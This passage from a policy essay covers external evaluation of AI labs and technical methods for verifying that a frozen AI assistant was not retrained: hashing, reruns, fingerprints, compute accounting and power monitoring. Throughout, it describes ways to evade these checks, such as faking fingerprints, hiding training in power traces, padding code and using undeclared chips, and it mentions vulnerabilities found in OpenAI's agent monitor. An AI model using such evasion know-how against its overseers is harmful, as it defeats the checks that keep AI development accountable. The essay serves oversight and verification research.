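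The understatement was more about pace than danger, because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. The February report had a similar weakness. In May, METR (2026) accepted that report's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

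This shows how a company may describe a number close to a limit that matters to it, though it doesn't show that Anthropic disguised capabilities work as safety work. So if an exemption required labs to certify that a project's effect on capability stayed below some level, the certificate should include the estimate, its range and the data behind it, not only whether the lab passed.

The redactions in METR's November assessment are a bigger obstacle to outside checks. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A regulator looking for hidden capabilities work would need the same material. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions limited how much of METR's work outsiders could check. But he defended them, saying the missing details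 had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

Companies removed or withheld much less from other METR reviews. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Companies seem most secretive about how they make models more capable,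 which an exemption's auditors would have to understand.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

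The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if their motives are admirable. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed, the careful ones will say less. An exemption that relies on such conversations would have to define in advance what staff may disclose and to whom, and the company should not be the only judge of whether they complied.

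### Evaluators inside the labs

Six days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. The fullest account of the terms is a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

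| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Control over publication | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto it | Any part |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace | Internal data and about 15 interviews; no direct use of unreleased models | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information |
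| METR staff now placed at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff can see | No veto | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| The four groups at OpenAI | What each group's agreed scope covers | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |

METR's new terms at Anthropic look stronger than those at OpenAI, with broader access and narrower grounds for redaction. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving four groups, so it doesn't depend on a single critic that the company could lose or replace. The exception for model architecture could matter for a research exemption, because designing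 a more efficient architecture is the most valuable kind of capabilities work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to check the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

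The October terms resolve part of this criticism by removing the veto, but they don't resolve Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for a government, and a bank can't remove them. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Even so, outsiders have found things that companies' own reports would probably not have revealed. One example is METR's calculation of 1.97. In another, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

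### Remedies and their costs

A legislature could have an outside body, rather than the company, grant each exemption. The body could refuse a project before it began and compare it with the rest of the company's portfolio, which would make it easier to spot a company choosing its research questions selectively. It would also slow research down, and most of the people qualified to serve on it work for the companies or know those who do. The AI Futures Project warns that companies will push to be declared safe under any process based on judgement, and that a hostile government could use such a process to punish a company it dislikes. IFP likewise wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. Fixed limits for routine projects would leave fewer decisions for companies or governments to influence.

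Compulsory publication removes a company's private reward for disguising capabilities work. But if a company does it anyway, publication gives the result to everybody, including companies that the ban does not cover. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research only as part of an international agreement. For the United States alone, it would limit compulsory publication to safety research, though it notes that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway. A company can also easily keep a stockpile out of publications by never writing up what it learned.

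Keeping exempt teams and chips apart from product teams would make it harder to relabel capabilities work as safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests a strict version in which AI systems may do safety research only on computing power whose results the company must publish. A company that claimed another cluster was doing safety work would then be admitting a breach. But some safety work requires close contact with the product. Researchers who improve the monitoring of live agents need to see those agents, and a separate team might spend months on faults that the product team had already fixed.

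A rule that findings stay out of products for a set time would reduce the temptation to choose research questions for quick commercial gain. But it would in effect make stockpiling lawful until that time ended. Meanwhile, customers would keep using models with faults the company knew how to fix. The rule would need an exception for urgent fixes, and an outsider would have to approve each use of it, since a company could call almost any improvement urgent.

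Whistleblower protection costs little and works against the abuses that are hardest to see from outside, because employees know a project's real purpose. IFP asks Congress to legislate for it. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power. However, an employee may be mistaken or may expose real secrets. A law could limit these risks by protecting disclosures to a regulator or an approved evaluator but not to the press.

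### Dropping the exemption

If none of this works well enough, the ban could have no exemption. The AI Futures Project considers this option for a rule that would let only models that finished training at least nine months ago help with AI research. The project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but not if the exemptions made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

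Limiting safety researchers to nine-month-old assistants would hinder them less than taking their assistants away. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the newest model can handle tasks about 2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7 times as long as a nine-month-old assistant can. The lag would be substantial, but it would stop growing because the permitted assistant would also improve over time.

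### The case against too much suspicion

Critics argue that strict conditions would drive safety work out of the labs with the best models. A company that has to publish its code, separate its staff and wait for a board's decision may choose to do less safety research, and a ban would not require it to do more. The burden would fall most heavily on the companies with the largest safety teams. IFP lists "avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies" among its criteria for any policy in this area.

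Outside researchers could take over some of the work, but usually with older or smaller models. Anthropic's staff use new models before the public knows about them, and METR did not test the unreleased ones itself even during its eleven weeks of unusual access. Researchers needed a production model to learn that Wen and colleagues' April method did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4. Supporters of strict rules can reply that a law could give independent researchers the right to work inside the labs. Such a law would also have to guarantee them computing power.

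Labs can also have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and a published attack on a model's safeguards is an obvious example. It said it made the November redactions because the details could speed up other developers, which fits the purpose of a ban on recursive self-improvement. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

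The conflict is smaller if the company must show everything to a regulator and can redact only the public version. The regulator's copy would be another target for spies, but the AI Futures Project thinks American AI companies are already far from secure against other states. A few cleared inspectors reading the evidence on the company's premises would add little to that risk.

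## Can outsiders verify that an AI assistant stayed frozen?

No single check would let inspectors on a company's premises confirm that an AI assistant stayed frozen. They would have to rule out that anyone altered its registered weights, that its answers come from other weights, and that the company's chips were training a replacement.

### Hashing the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An inspector can record the hash of the assistant's weights on the freezing date and recompute it months later. If the two hashes match, the file is identical. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a company can publish it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing companies that run language models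 for customers, starts with this step.

A matching hash does not show which file the company is running. The company could keep the registered file in storage and run a retrained copy, or it could load the registered file and attach a LoRA or a steering vector. The hash can also change without any training. Companies often compress weights to fewer bits so that a model costs less to run, and the compressed file has a different hash. The company would therefore have to register every version it intends to use.

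### Rerunning logged requests

To link answers to weights, the company logs each request with its prompt, settings and answer. The inspector picks a random sample, runs the registered weights on the same prompts and compares the results. The check takes less computing time than producing the answers did, because the model can process a finished text in parallel instead of one token at a time.

If the comparison exposes every substituted answer it covers, the inspector's odds of catching one follow the same formula as in a random review of training runs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that these odds do not depend on the total number of records. If 0.1% of the records are false, an inspector who checks 3,200 has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But if a company used a retrained assistant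 for only ten important requests in a million, the same number of checks would have a 97% chance of missing all ten.

#### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. The 16-bit format that many models use can't represent every whole number above 256, only the even ones up to 512. In this format 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

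Different chips add numbers in different orders, and even one chip may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that gave the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

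An inspector therefore shouldn't generate a new answer and compare the two texts. She should feed the company's answer to the registered weights and ask, at each position, whether they would have chosen the same next token. A model normally picks tokens by giving each candidate a score and adding random noise. If the company has recorded the seed that produced the noise, the inspector can recreate it and calculate

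gap = (score + noise of the token the inspector gets) − (score + noise of the token in the log)

The gap is zero when the tokens agree. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, so the inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high. With the threshold set to accuse an honest operator 1% of the time, the method separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chip types, the method missed the smallest changes to one of the three models, such as slightly more random sampling. It detected them when the inspector used the same hardware and software as the operator.

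Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not light fine-tuning, which is the most important change for a freeze to rule out. A LoRA trained on a narrow task might leave most answers to ordinary requests unchanged, so the inspector should draw part of her sample from the research where retraining would have helped most.

#### Fingerprints and proofs

A second approach records a fingerprint of the model's activations as it answers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores the 128 largest values from the last layer once every 32 tokens, since rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes after encoding. In tests on three small open models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that its single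 threshold fails on minor changes such as compression. Their own fingerprint detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

A more serious weakness of using fingerprints to check a freeze is that they show only that the registered weights could have processed a text, not that those weights generated it. A company could have a newer model write the answer and then run the frozen one over it to produce a perfect fingerprint. The token comparison is harder to fake because the registered weights have to produce the same words.

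Both methods require the inspector to run the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that a TOPLOC check needs the weights and a lot of chip memory, and a company will not hand its best model to an outsider. The rerun would have to happen on the company's premises or in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe as difficult in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

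Cryptographic proofs could remove this requirement. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide the model's computation into chunks and choose which ones the operator must prove only after the operator has committed to the intermediate results. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the operator committed to 163 chunks and proved five of them in 21 minutes. The verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without seeing the weights. Ong and colleagues estimate that an older method would have needed about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

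This is fast progress, but the prototype proves the answers of a converted model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and this model's most likely next token matched the original's only about 85% of the time. Sampling can also miss small changes. Full retraining changes nearly every chunk, so any sample should expose it, but a steering vector added at one layer might affect only one chunk, which five proofs out of 163 would usually miss.

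### Job logs and what they leave out

A log of requests covers the assistant's answers, but inspectors also need a log of every job the scheduler runs. A useful entry would record who submitted the job, who approved it, which chips it used and for how long, and hashes of its code, data and any weights it read or wrote. An inspector could then search for training jobs that started from the assistant's weights and ask what happened to the results.

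To make the log tamper-evident, the company links its entries in a chain:

hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁ and entry n)

Each new hash depends on every earlier entry. If the company sends the latest hash to the inspector every hour, it can't later rewrite an old entry without producing hashes that conflict with the ones she already holds.

The chain protects only recorded entries. If an engineer starts a job without going through the scheduler, there is no entry to alter and the chain stays intact. Omissions are more dangerous than false entries because an inspector can rerun a job that was recorded falsely, but she has nothing to rerun if the entry is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of declared work and the absence of undeclared work as separate goals. The second goal requires evidence from outside the company's own records.

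Network traffic is one source of evidence that an assistant stayed frozen. Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes. The company keeps the data and must produce any part of it that an auditor later requests. Light splitters on the cables let the company and the auditor both watch the hashes leave, so neither has to trust the other's processors. A secret job could still run inside, but any results sent out by cable would be hashed. If researchers outside the building used a retrained assistant, its answers would be among the hashed traffic, and recomputing them with the frozen version could reveal the retraining.

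The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would also need someone else to guard the building against hidden transmitters.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting checks for unreported jobs by comparing the chips' capacity with the company's reported use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which verified receipts account for the site's total capacity, leaving none for unreported jobs.

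Take a site with 1,000 H100-class chips. In 30 days at full rate in 16-bit arithmetic, it can perform

1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the company can't explain 5% of this compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP is unaccounted for, which is more than MIRI's treaty draft allows for further training of an existing model. To rule out a single run of 10²² FLOP, the accounts must be accurate to about 0.4%, because the whole site could finish such a run in 2.8 hours. Larger sites need proportionally more accurate accounts.

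| Chips at the site | Capacity in 30 days | Largest gap that rules out a 10²² run | Largest gap that rules out a 10²³ run | Largest gap that rules out a 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% | 4% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

These figures assume a secret job runs at full rate. At a more realistic 40%, the permissible gaps are two and a half times as long, but 8-bit arithmetic would halve them.

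The difficulty is that chips rarely run at full rate. Baker and colleagues report that chips may achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software, and that no simple measurement reveals the true figure. Suppose the inspector has confirmed that the 1,000-chip site ran the assistant for 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, a fifth of its capacity. The company says its chips were busy all month at 20% efficiency. If a well-run site could have reached 25%, the same work needed only

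5.2 × 10²³ ÷ (0.25 × 2.6 × 10²⁴) = 80% of the chip-hours

The company could have spent the other 20% on training. At 40% efficiency, that would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the draft's limit for further training. A dispute over five percentage points of efficiency can therefore hide a large violation.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector assume efficient operation and help honest companies achieve it, possibly for a fee, since greater efficiency would lower their power bills. A dishonest company could also fill the gap by declaring the same job twice or submitting code full of calculations that it never performs. The inspector can search for duplicates and examine the code, but Baker and colleagues consider the padded code harder to deal with.

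Compute accounting can help inspectors rule out a large new model, but even excellent accounts would be little help in detecting light retraining of the existing assistant. The 1,000-chip site could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in 42 seconds, so inspectors have to rely on reruns to detect this.

### Telling training from inference

An inspector who can't account for every operation might still recognise training by heavy data traffic between distant groups of chips. When many chips train one model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic, one full set of corrections is about 140 gigabytes, whereas a 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes of text.

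Scher and Thiergart propose turning this difference into a physical limit. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but a link to everything else that is fast enough only for text, not for corrections. They regard this as one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. But 128 H100s at full rate can perform 10²² FLOP in 22 hours on their own, so the limit obstructs only large runs. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken it further, which is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research on such methods.

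Power use is another sign of training, because a training run alternates between heavy calculation and communication and updates the weights at every step. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces. A classifier separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports similar accuracy using readings from the chips themselves, but accuracy fell when operators disguised the training.

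Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and had it flag everything else, so he did not have to anticipate how an operator might disguise training. On one H200 running a small model, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training that the operator had inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a 1,000-chip site with a monitor on each chip would get about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips or wait for repeated alarms.

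The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a half-hour recording, the detector missed one type of hidden training completely. It still flagged nearly all openly declared training, so testing it with that would not have revealed the sabotage. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) looked for the rhythm a large training run produces in power use, which repeats about once a second and drifts as chips slow down or warm up. In simulations, the method recognised at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid up to 73% of the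 five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, and in small training experiments the disguise required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. Nobody has yet repeated this at a real data centre, where other machines with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

The simulation also shows that such a meter would reveal little about small jobs. Its compliant data centre contained eight minor training and fine-tuning runs, which the method treated as background. A research exemption deliberately allows small runs like these. If the lab may train probes and model organisms, detecting some training doesn't prove a violation, and the inspector has to find out which model the lab was training.

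### From Shavit's scheme to a verifiable data centre

Much of this work builds on a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 for checking training. As Baker and colleagues describe it, chips would securely log values while running. The company would later declare its training runs, and inspectors would rerun parts of them to check whether the declared code and data reproduce the logged values.

In such a rerun, the inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. A dishonest lab might splice together records from different runs, or write "training" code that copies prepared weights out of the data. Baker and colleagues list several defences. The inspector can require that the starting weights and data order be random, and can test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent data best, as expected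 from real training. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Random ordering also fails for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during the run. Under an exemption, such reruns could confirm that a declared model organism was what the lab said it was.

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so anyone cheating would have to defeat them all. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They also designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and retraining one assistant is a much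 smaller project.

IFP says most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It proposes that a consortium of government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to combine these technologies and show what they cost. This would probably take a series of pilot projects, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat each one. IFP also suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about their computing clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. That would address a weakness of the experiments above, in which the same researchers usually designed both the detector and the disguises.

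Barnett and colleagues put monitoring and restriction at the level of the data centre in their highest category of readiness for control measures, meaning no technological hurdles. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett and colleagues include blunt measures such as switches that turn the chips off. In both assessments, monitoring through hardware in the chips lacks even working prototypes. MIRI's treaty draft allows for this by requiring owners to turn off any chips that inspectors can't get enough assurance about, and to leave them off until inspectors can.

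Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. Under the treaty draft, inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, along with cameras and meters. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. They hope engineers could add it to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

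### Dangerous research on permitted weights

The checks described so far cover which weights ran and whether anyone trained new ones. They don't establish whether the assistant did forbidden research with its weights unchanged. Scher and colleagues judge that the absence of new training is "much easier" to verify than the absence of forbidden research. Training a large model requires many chips and leaves physical signs, but a frozen assistant produces the same kind of traffic and power use whether it is designing a faster training method or an audit.

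To tell safety work from capabilities work, someone has to read what the assistant wrote. Scher and colleagues note that AI companies already scan their models' use for attempts to build biological weapons, but doubt that anyone knows how much these scans miss. They warn that such monitoring will become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improve. There would also be too much text for people to read. IFP mentions that a trusted AI inspector could read confidential material, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. The inspector would still have to decide what counts as capabilities work, and the two governments would have to agree on a model they both trust.

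Exemptions based on weights and training have an advantage over those based on subject matter, because inspectors may be able to check the first kind within a few years. To check a rule that lets an assistant study safety but not capabilities, inspectors would have to rely mostly on the lab's records and staff.

### What stays invisible

The most complete set of checks would still miss several ways to make a frozen assistant more useful or to get around the freeze.

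| What the company does | Why the checks still pass | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes better prompts | The registered weights produced the answers | Reading a sample of prompts |
| Builds up the assistant's memory | The notes reach the model as part of its prompts | Comparing the memory files at intervals |
| Improves the scaffold | The software is separate from the weights | Registering each version |
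| Uses undeclared chips | Logs and meters cover only declared sites | Chip tracking, intelligence work or an employee |
| Applies the findings to a successor model | People take the findings away and use them later | Interviews and a comparison of training methods |

The first three may be lawful, but prompts can also hide a violation. A company could have a forbidden newer model write a solution, then paste it into the frozen assistant's prompt and ask for a tidy version. The assistant's reply would pass every rerun because the registered weights did write it. Only someone who read the prompt and asked where the solution came from would notice.

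Undeclared chips undermine all the technical checks. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Lightly retraining an assistant takes far fewer than 100, and the 16 that the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring could be enough.

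Findings can spread without using any chips. If a researcher explains the assistant's main idea to a colleague who trains the next model, evaluators working inside the company might hear of it, but hashes and meters would not detect the conversation.
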